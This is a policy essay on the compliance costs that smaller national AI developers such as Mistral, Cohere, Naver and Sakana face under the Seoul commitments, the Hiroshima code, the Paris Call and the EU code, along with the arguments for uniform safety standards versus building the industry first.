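# How smaller national AI industries can meet international AI safety norms, and what it costs them

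## What the international norms ask, and of whom

Developers train general-purpose AI models on broad data so that the models can do many tasks and other companies can build them into many products. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest ones. Companies in France, Canada, South Korea, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere also train them, and several have signed the same international safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Signatories promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish the limits they set on risk and, in the extreme case, not to release a model. Governments, researchers and firms disagree about how much this burdens a company with a fraction of a leading laboratory's money and staff, and about how a government should weigh that burden against its hope of having a domestic AI industry.

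### The developers and their governments

A smaller national developer is an organisation outside the leading US and Chinese laboratories that trains its own general-purpose models. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto are probably the best known. South Korea has Naver, which runs the country's main search engine, and Samsung Electronics. In Abu Dhabi, the technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, train models. Sakana AI is based in Tokyo and Domyn in Milan.

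Naver and Samsung can pay for AI research out of large existing businesses, while Abu Dhabi's government funds the Technology Innovation Institute. Canada plans to invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, calls a "Canadian champion". A government in that position is both an investor in the company and the authority that would have to enforce any safety rules against it.

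The usual measure of scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them at full speed would need almost four months to reach the threshold. Real training runs achieve well under half that speed, so they would take most of a year. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) places both Mistral and Cohere below the threshold, based on outside estimates of their compute as of July 2026.

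That finding determines how to classify their home countries. International-relations scholars have never agreed on a definition of "middle power". In writing on AI, the term has usually meant the richest economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues do not use wealth as a criterion, because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. They count a country or bloc as an AI middle power if it hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market, as a rule-maker whose neighbours copy it, or as a negotiator. Such a country or bloc has to govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax".

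Unlike most middle powers, France and Canada each host a company that trains general-purpose models, so their regulators can oversee a developer during training, when a model's abilities are set. But these companies' models are not the strongest ones that French and Canadian citizens use.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company. The other six were smaller national developers: Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit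 2024* (2024).

The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, sets out a sequence of work that underlies the framework.

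1. The company assesses the risks of a model across its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It takes account of how well its safeguards work and of tests by outsiders, among them its home government.
2. It sets thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduce it. It explains how it chose them, gives specific examples, and monitors how close each model comes. An outsider should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one.
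3. It sets out how it will keep risk below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by guarding its unreleased parameters against theft.
4. It writes down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard brings the risk back down, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this, and gives named people the responsibility and the resources.
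6. It tells the public how it is carrying out the promises, except where that would raise the risk or give away commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. It shares the fuller version with trusted bodies such as its home government.

Suppose a developer commits to a threshold: its model must not give someone with an undergraduate degree in chemistry effective help in making a nerve agent. Before release, the developer hires chemists to try to get that help from the model. If they succeed, it trains the model to refuse, adds filters that block such requests, and has the chemists try again. If they succeed again and the developer has no further safeguards to add, it has promised not to release the model, however much it spent on training.

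The signatories also affirmed existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by both staff and outsiders, protection against insider threats, rewards for people who report flaws, and tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

How much of this applies to a smaller developer depends on the meaning of "frontier AI", the only kind the commitments cover. The signatories defined it as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", but did not specify a date for the comparison. If it means the most advanced models today, a company that stays a year behind never makes a frontier model, and its duties to assess risks and hold back releases never begin. If it means the models of May 2024, nearly every serious developer passed the mark some time ago. The duty to publish is harder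 to avoid this way, because the UK government's press release said the companies "will each publish safety frameworks", with no exemption for those behind the frontier. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025, though this does not establish whether each signatory kept its word.

Governments made their own promise in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons. With common thresholds, a small company would not have had to decide for itself how much help with pathogens its AI could give.

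### The Hiroshima code

The G7 governments had already written a broader and looser norm. In October 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process, they issued an international code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Developers should identify and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse of released products, and report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do. They should share information about incidents, publish their policies on governance and risk, and secure their systems against intruders and insiders. They should also label AI-generated content where technically feasible, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The remaining actions cover safety research, technical standards and work on global problems such as climate and health.

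In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies that take part answer a common questionnaire about their practices, including how they test for risks, handle incidents and mark synthetic content. The OECD publishes the answers so that readers can compare companies, though the answers are self-reported.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the code does not require a company to set thresholds or to say beforehand at what point it would stop. This matters a good deal to a small firm, which can fill in the questionnaire by describing what it already does, with no new tests. Like the Seoul signatories, the G7 aimed at the top of the field. Schwab and colleagues note that it limited the code's scope to "the most advanced AI systems", so a smaller developer that reports under the scheme is mostly doing so voluntarily.

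### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest norm is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting of about fifty political leaders, AI executives and researchers that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Its three parts cover evaluation, responsibility and warning systems. The full text is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

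In it, developers of frontier models firmly promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". The second promise goes beyond Seoul, where the companies promised nothing so specific about systems they run only in-house. The phrase "within their control" limits this promise, because a developer that has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, cannot switch off other people's copies.

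The wording on outside testing is softer. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't currently admit outside testers could sign this without changing its practice. The developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models, for example by abliteration, which means editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses requests. They likewise "recognize" the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and protection for researchers who raise concerns inside the company.

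All signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is the strongest language in the declaration, but what it requires depends entirely on the standards those authorities have established, and in a country with none it requires nothing. Governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise the need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

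The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. This part got little attention but may be the most useful to a small company, because a firm without its own safety department could borrow from the repository if the signatories build it.

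Sources disagree about who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. Three of the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, are large American ones. The other seven are Mistral AI, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Hugging Face. The civil society groups are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaves out Sakana AI. It is probably wrong about Japan, since the German-language news site Sumikai reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) that the Japanese prime minister took part without signing.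 Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also counts six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories, so the lists may change again.

Set beside the original Seoul list, the Paris list shows how little the two groups of smaller developers overlap.

| Developer | Home | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
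| Mistral AI | France | Signed | Signed |
| Cohere | Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Naver | South Korea | Signed | No |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Signed | No |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Signed | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Signed | No |
| Sakana AI | Japan | No | Signed (missing from the Dutch list) |
| Domyn | Italy | No | Signed |
| Black Forest Labs | Germany | No | Signed |
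| Synthesia | United Kingdom | No | Signed |

Only Mistral and Cohere signed both. Neither government lists South Korea, which co-hosted the 2024 summit, or the United Arab Emirates among the countries that signed in Paris. Some newcomers, such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars, gave up very little by signing. The specific duties in the Call fall on "developers of frontier models", a term the signatories left undefined.

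The United States, China, Google and Meta are among the absentees. Scott adds that nobody has yet explained how anyone will enforce the commitments. According to Stanciuc, CeSIA (Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA), an independent French think tank that works on major AI risks, also thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") made much the same complaint in February 2026, after the international AI summit in New Delhi. The title refers to the seven pillars of that summit's declaration.

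The wording of the Paris Call supports the criticism. It has no deadline, no penalty and no body to check compliance. It also has no shared limit on risk, two and a half years after twenty-seven governments agreed in Seoul to develop one. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but the Call doesn't repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks the company cannot reduce. It does cover things the Seoul companies left vague or left out, such as shutdown during internal use and early warning of serious incidents. Because there is no penalty, a smaller developer risks little by signing. The lack of shared limits helps it less, because each company still has to decide by itself what counts as too dangerous.

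### Pledges, codes and duties

All three documents are voluntary pledges, so no court or regulator can act on the pledge alone. If a company signs one and then skips an outside test it promised, journalists and customers may hold it to account, and its home government may complain.

A binding duty is a requirement that a legislature has written into law. An authority can demand evidence of compliance, and a company that fails to comply can face a fine or lose access to the market. The European Union and South Korea have both passed laws with duties for developers of large models.

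Codes that help a company show it complies with a law fall between the two. The main example is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing it is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs, and the code offers one recognised way to show that a company has met them. A developer that doesn't sign must design its own way of showing compliance and defend it to the regulator. That is easier for a company with a large legal department, so such a code can be worth more to a small firm than to a big one, provided the small firm can afford to do what it requires.

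Binding duties on model developers are still rare in middle powers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas. Yet only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required a model developer to have its model evaluated. Existing duties mostly fall on businesses that deploy or buy AI systems. Until a smaller developer sells into the European market, the norms that apply to it as a model builder are therefore likely to be mostly voluntary.

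Ignoring the voluntary norms could still be risky for a company. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect shared assessments and common standards to turn voluntary commitments into market expectations that work much like regulation. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into law. A developer that signs a pledge today may later be legally required to do what it pledged.

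### What a developer pays with

Meeting these norms takes money, scarce expertise and time, and a company runs short of each at a different point. The money goes to computing time for test runs, contracts with outside evaluators, and security for the model's parameters. Expertise is harder to buy because few people can judge whether a model's answer about a virus would really help an attacker, and the leading laboratories and government institutes compete to hire them. Testing also lengthens the time to market, because a finished model waits while rivals bring out their own products.

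The resources needed vary from one promise to the next. Filling in the Hiroshima questionnaire takes some weeks of staff time. Setting a defensible threshold for biological risk takes specialists whom a small company probably does not employ. Holding back a finished model could cost a firm with one main product most of a year's revenue, while a company like Google has other sources of revenue. Money can partly make up for a lack of expertise and time, since a rich developer can hire outside experts, whereas a poor one has to train its own staff and wait.

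People who accept this general picture still favor four different policies. Supporters of a single standard hold that a dangerous model is as dangerous from a small company as from a large one, so every developer should meet the same safety requirements. Others want to build the industry first, arguing that a country will end up dependent on foreign developers unless it has capable ones of its own before it imposes duties on them. Lawmakers in South Korea and the European Union have chosen duties that rise with scale, with the heaviest on the largest models and light ones for most small developers. A fourth group thinks that a middle power gains little by regulating how models are trained, and should instead secure access to the best foreign systems and govern how people use them.

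## The case for one safety standard for every developer

Supporters of a single standard hold that once a small company's model can do the same dangerous things as a leading laboratory's, the company owes the public the same safeguards. They do not want every start-up to test its chatbot for help with nerve agents. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks for an international agreement under which "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". CeSIA and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and more than 300 prominent people have signed. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, but governments had not done so by early December.

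The argument has four premises: danger depends on what a model can do, developers who cut corners bear little of the resulting harm, an open-weight release is permanent, and one lenient country makes it harder for others to stay strict.

### Capability, not origin

A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is equally useful to that novice whether it comes from Seoul or San Francisco. Schwab and colleagues add a technical reason to look at the model itself, which is that every product other companies build on it inherits the abilities it gained in training. For instance, training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children, and if it can, people can generate that imagery wherever the model is available.

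Laboratories that study viruses already share a common safety standard. They follow one of four biosafety levels, and *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* explains that the level depends on how lethal the virus is. A small university with a sample of Ebola must meet the same requirements as any other laboratory that holds the virus.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*. He was arguing that the French army should keep Mythos away from its code, so he had a commercial reason to rate his own models highly. But if he is right, Mistral needs the same safeguards against hackers as Anthropic does.

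The premise is weaker for harms that depend on how many people use a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the safety chapter of the EU code, lists a model's reach alongside its capabilities among the things that can increase systemic risk. A persuasive chatbot with a hundred thousand users cannot sway an election the way an equally persuasive one with hundreds of millions could, but a single user may be enough to carry out a chemical attack with a model's help.

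### Who pays for the harm

Bengio and colleagues describe many AI harms as externalities, which means the harm falls on someone other than the party that causes it. They conclude that companies may not have enough incentive to reduce these harms.

Suppose a company has finished a model, and releasing it as it is carries a 1 per cent chance that someone will use it in an attack that does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million. A $2 million round of testing and repair would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to $2million, preventing $8 million of expected harm. Suppose also that the company would bear 5 per cent of any damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, and that its home country, including the company, would bear 10 per cent.

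| Whose losses count | Share of the damage | Expected harm the test prevents | Cost of the test | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 5% | $0.4 million | $2 million | No |
| The home country's | 10% | $0.8 million | $2 million | No |
| Everyone's | 100% | $8 million | $2 million | Yes |

The company is $1.6 million better off if it skips the test. It would have to bear a quarter of the damage for testing to pay for itself. A government that counted only its own residents' losses would have no reason to require the test either. Other countries cannot fully protect themselves with good laws because, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), even states with fairly robust governance "remain indirectly exposed".

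The usual remedy is to make the company pay for all the damage, so that it has a reason to test. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing liability law can do this, because victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice and because several companies often share responsibility for one product. Even perfect liability would give a small company too little reason to test. A company worth $200 million can't lose more than that, however much a court awards, so the test would save it only $1.6 million in expected losses, less than the test costs. A company worth $100 billion could lose the full billion and would test. Liability alone therefore gives small developers a weaker reason to be careful than large ones, which is a good argument against exempting small developers from a direct duty to test.

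This argument depends on the 1 per cent figure for the chance of an attack. If the chance were one in ten thousand, the expected harm would be $100,000 and the test would not be worth its price to anyone. The argument therefore needs evidence that models behind the frontier are dangerous enough to justify the test.

### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that discovers a flaw in its model can fix it for every user at once if the model runs only on the company's own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also retrain open-weight models to get round their built-in safeguards. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who saved one.

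This matters for small developers because many of them publish weights to win users from better-known rivals. If a regulator gives a young company light duties and tightens them only after the first serious incident, the change comes too late for an open-weight model that caused the incident. Some of the safety work also has to happen before training. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can prevent later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

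In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performs close to the best American ones. But according to CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts"), Moonshot published no safety evaluation.

One could reply that once Kimi K3 is out, another model of similar strength adds little danger. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk of a release, and warn that many small increases can add up to a large one. The EU code is partly consistent with the reply, since it exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing the weaker model. But it also means one careless release can lower the legal requirements for other developers.

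### One lenient country

Bengio and colleagues observe that governments may have to choose between advancing domestic AI and imposing safety measures that slow it, "particularly if they perceive other countries as not adopting comparable measures". Companies might also move to wherever the rules are weakest. The red-lines campaign argues in its answers to common questions, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, that a binding treaty would prevent such a "race to the bottom". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) also warns about countries that deregulate for a competitive advantage. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the EU repeated this warning at a UN meeting on AI in the summer of 2026.

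To illustrate the race with the earlier numbers, suppose ten countries each have one such developer and each bear a tenth of the harm from every model. Requiring the test costs each country $2 million, but if none requires it, each suffers $8 million of extra expected harm. A country that drops the requirement while the others keep it saves $2 million and suffers only $0.8 million more in expected harm. Each therefore has a reason to drop the requirement, but if all do, each ends up $6 million worse off than if all had kept it.

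I think the least secure of the four premises is that real governments and companies behave like this. A company's location also depends on investors, skilled staff and access to chips, so safety rules would have to be quite expensive to make it move. A large market can also hold foreign companies to its standard without a treaty. For example, a drug company that moves abroad must still follow American rules to sell to American patients. Drug makers compete fiercely but rarely race to the bottom on safety, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes to regulators who demand extensive testing before a sale, heavy liability, and buyers who prefer proven medicines.

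Market access works less well for open-weight models, because people elsewhere can download them anyway. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said that Meta had refused to sign the code and had added a notice to its downloads telling users not to deploy the model in the EU. He expected the EU's AI Office to reject this as a way of complying.

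In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a stronger penalty for free-riding. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. This would hit smaller AI industries hard, since nearly all of them rely on imported chips. It would also need agreement from governments whose priorities differ. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN meeting, and Brookings reports that most groups ranked safety first, while only governments put building their own capacity first.

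### The same outcome or the same procedures?

"The same standard" can mean equal outcomes or equal procedures. Under equal outcomes, every model with a given dangerous ability must be below the same level of risk, and the developer chooses how to achieve that. Under equal procedures, every developer runs the same tests, files the same reports and employs the same kinds of specialist. Suppose two companies must stop their models from helping with nerve agents. The large one has thirty specialists and screens every conversation. The small one removes the relevant chemistry from its training data and has a government institute test the result. If attackers do equally badly against both models, the companies have achieved the same outcome by different procedures.

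Most supporters of a single standard accept different procedures for meeting it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concedes that coordination "does not require identical regulation everywhere", provided that countries deal with the gaps between their rules. Campos also prefers setting goals to prescribing means. He argues that a company finds it harder to game a single measure when it must also show that the measure serves the overall goal of acceptable risk. Bengio and colleagues list reduced regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of international coordination. That drawback is smaller if countries agree only on the outcome and keep trying different ways to reach it.

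The EU code comes fairly close to this design. Every signatory, whatever its size, must find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it. But a small company may write a less detailed report, ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluators, and replace a listed security measure with another that does the same job. If it searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty. Much of the procedure is still fixed, however. Samwald and colleagues call for "state-of-the-art" evaluations by qualified people, such as those with a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and suggest allowing at least twenty working days for most evaluations.

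The code's outcome is also less equal than it looks, because each company sets its own level of acceptable risk and justifies it to the AI Office. CeSIA compares this unfavourably with aviation. Under European rules for large aeroplanes, Airbus and a newcomer building its first airliner must both keep the probability of any failure capable of destroying the aircraft below one in a billion per flight hour. The regulator's own pilots also take part in the test flights.

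Nobody can yet set a figure like that for AI. Bengio and colleagues state that computer scientists cannot provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A regulator who can't measure the outcome has to look at the developer's procedures instead. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, has also published an argument that regulation should often focus on a developer's conduct as a whole, because some risks, such as sabotage by an insider, may have nothing to do with a model's properties. In practice, a rule that requires equal outcomes tends to become one that requires equal procedures, and this will affect small companies more than large ones.

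### Does equal treatment protect the biggest firms?

A test costs about the same whether the model earns a lot or a little. A $2 million test would cost 5 per cent of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 million, and 0.01 per cent for one that earns $20 billion. Critics conclude that uniform rules protect incumbents. The trade group ACT complained that a 2025 draft of the EU code in effect held small firms to "the same standards as major developers" and mentioned flexibility without explaining what it would mean for them. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay critical of early plans to regulate frontier AI, argues for openness and broad consultation instead of quick controls.

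The final EU code gives incumbents another advantage, perhaps unintentionally. A developer can skip outside evaluation for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model", usually one that has already been through the full process. Campos gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together and, after showing that the largest is safe, has very little left to do for the others. A newcomer with one model has no earlier model to use as a reference. It could use another company's model only if it had access to everything a full assessment would require, including the parameters, and rivals rarely share that much.

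One reply from supporters, made by CeSIA, is that the EU's safety duties bind "only a handful of frontier providers", so most small firms never face them. That is true, but a small developer will face them if its model becomes capable enough. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* looks at companies that build products on other people's models, which far outnumber those that train their own. These companies pay less to comply if the model's maker has already met the safety requirements. This is a good reason for a government to worry less about small firms in general, but it does not help a would-be national champion.

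Belfield expects compliance to cost "a small fraction" of development, since only rich companies can afford a frontier training run. He assumes that capability will keep following training compute, and acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if, for example, algorithms improved significantly. A single standard is meant to catch any company that matches the frontier with far less compute, and compliance would be a larger fraction of that company's development costs.

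CeSIA also argues that aviation developed because of its safety standards. Passengers probably do fly more because they trust the aircraft. But the example is a weak answer to the worry about incumbents, because Airbus and Boeing build most of the world's large airliners. Certification is only one reason for that, but it can't have made it easier for new manufacturers to enter the market.

A more promising reply is for governments to require testing of every capable model but pay for it when the developer is small. The $2 million test prevents $8 million of expected harm whoever pays for it. The EU code goes a little way towards this by letting the AI Office offer small firms "support or resources", though it doesn't promise any. A government that counted only the $0.8 million of harm to its own residents would not fund the test alone, so countries would have to share the cost as well as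 the rule. If they won't, supporters of the single standard must, to be consistent, accept that the small company should not release its model and that fewer companies will compete with the leaders.

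## The case for building the industry first

If safety rules leave only a few American and Chinese companies able to release capable models, every other country will have to buy its AI from them. Supporters of building the industry first see this dependence as the greater danger. They want governments to keep regulation light and spend public money on models, chips and skills until domestic developers can compete. Few reject safety rules outright, and they mostly disagree with other camps about what should come first.

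### An old argument for protection

The case for building the industry first is a version of the infant-industry argument in economics. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1791 that America's young factories needed government help to compete with established British ones. John Stuart Mill accepted such help in 1848, but only if it was temporary and the industry could later survive without it. Charles Bastable, a later economist, added that the eventual gains must exceed the cost of the protection.

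With a tariff, domestic buyers pay that cost through higher prices. Postponing a safety duty adds risk, much of which falls on people abroad. In the earlier example, a $2 million test cut the chance of a $1 billion attack from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and the home country bore 10 per cent of any damage. Suppose the government postpones the test for five years and the company releases one model a year. The second row of the table is for much weaker models, where the chance of an attack is one in ten thousand and a test would again prevent four-fifths of the harm.

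| Chance of an attack, per model | Saved on tests | Extra expected harm at home | Extra expected harm worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| 0.01% | $10 million | $0.04 million | $0.4 million |

For the weak models, postponing the test saves far more than it risks. For the dangerous ones, it saves one company $10 million but exposes the world to $40 million of expected harm, so the industry would have to produce at least $30 million of later benefits to make up the difference. The home country still comes out $6 million ahead, so its government may well postpone the test.

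Mill's time limit is also hard to apply. A tariff law can name an expiry date, but a government's promise to adopt safety rules "once we have caught up" has no fixed end, because the leaders keep advancing.

### The companies' version

Ha Jung-woo, who then ran AI development at Naver, argued in August 2024 that South Korea's parliament should pass narrower laws to promote the industry and educate users before it spent time on an all-encompassing AI law (Yoo, 2024, *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*). He said that other governments were offering their industries billions of dollars, while the experts South Korea had trained were leaving. He also warned against copying the EU's AI Act, because South Korea's society, politics and legal system were too different. Naver had a commercial interest in this, since it sells national AI systems to countries such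 as Saudi Arabia that don't want to depend on American or Chinese technology.

Parliament passed a general AI law four months later. In June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha his senior secretary for AI. The law took effect the following January, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines. The grace period fits the order of priorities Ha had recommended, but it was a government decision, so we can't infer from it whether he now favours the law itself.

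Mistral AI's undated white paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, proposes 22 measures, most of which concern visas, investment, public purchasing and data. Mistral complains that duplicative reporting duties "place a disproportionate burden on smaller actors and hinder innovation". It proposes common templates, a single portal for reporting incidents, and exemptions for companies that have already met an equivalent duty under another law. It also wants new rules to apply only once the standards and guidelines that explain them are available.

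Mistral presents these changes as simplification that would keep the aims of the rules intact. It doesn't ask to skip tests for dangerous abilities, and it proposes new duties. AI providers with revenues above €500 million would have to report on their environmental impact if they want public contracts, and the largest training runs in the EU would have to use certified European computing infrastructure. These duties would probably burden larger foreign rivals more than Mistral.

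European companies went further in July 2025, when more than forty chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter asking the European Commission to pause the main duties of the AI Act for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. They had a point about timing, because the Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose models that month, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission refused the pause. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it left the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models in place. Mistral had agreed to sign the code within weeks of asking for the pause, so it evidently thought it could comply without the extra time.

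### Japan's law without penalties

In early 2024 the Japanese government signalled a preference for strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Japan's AI Promotion Act*. In May 2025 parliament instead passed a law to promote AI. The Cabinet Office explains the decision in a one-page summary, saying that "Japan is lagging behind in AI development and use" and that many citizens are concerned about the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* that Japan ranked only twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

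The law requires very little of developers. Under Article 7, companies that develop or use AI should try to make active use of it, and they "must cooperate" with government measures. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) ("Japan's AI legislation") notes that this is in substance the only one of the 28 articles that addresses companies. The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), contains no duty to test a model, set a risk threshold or report an incident. The government publishes guidelines on such matters and must base them on international norms under Article 13, but compliance is voluntary.

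Officials can ask for information in two ways. Article 16 lets the state study AI trends and cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Article 25 lets the AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, ask private companies for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary". If it asked Sakana AI whether a new model could write malicious software, Sakana would have a duty to cooperate, but nobody could use this law to fine it or order it to withdraw the model if it refused. FPF cites Japanese press reports that the government could probably name the company publicly in a serious case, and thinks the damage to its reputation might be a powerful deterrent in Japan.

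In return, the state offers computing power, data and money:

- Article 12 commits it to expand shared computing facilities and datasets and to open them to companies.
- Since February 2024 the industry ministry's GENIAC programme has helped developers obtain computing power and has put them in touch with organisations that hold useful data.
- The government plans to give about 1 trillion yen ($6.3 billion) over five years to a new company that will build Japan's largest foundation model, according to Çelebi (2025), in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI*.

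Tsuruoka (2025), in *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing Japan's AI competitiveness and AI safety"), explains the ministry's reasoning that relying entirely on foreign AI could widen Japan's deficit in digital services. In 2024, Japan paid 6.7 trillion yen more for foreign digital services than it earned from its own.

The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) aimed to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office of Japan, July 2026) keeps that aim and adds "AI Sovereignty", meaning the ability to choose and run trustworthy AI without depending too much on any one country or company. The government is also a customer. It has given 180,000 employees access to an AI service called GENAI and plans to make active use of Japanese models in it.

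### India's guidelines

India has no general AI law. In November 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which list "Innovation over Restraint" as one of seven principles. The ministry concluded that existing laws on information technology, personal data and consumer protection could deal with most risks for now. It recommended voluntary commitments by companies, a national database of AI incidents, a governance group to coordinate ministries, and a larger role for India's AI Safety Institute in testing and research.

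The guidelines give developers no new duties. The safety institute can ask for access to a model, but the developer can refuse without penalty. Regulators and courts can still act if the model breaks an older law, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

India's government mainly offers cheap computing. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion) over five years. The mission has assembled more than 38,000 AI chips, which start-ups and researchers can rent for less than a dollar an hour. The government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first company to build a national model with this support.

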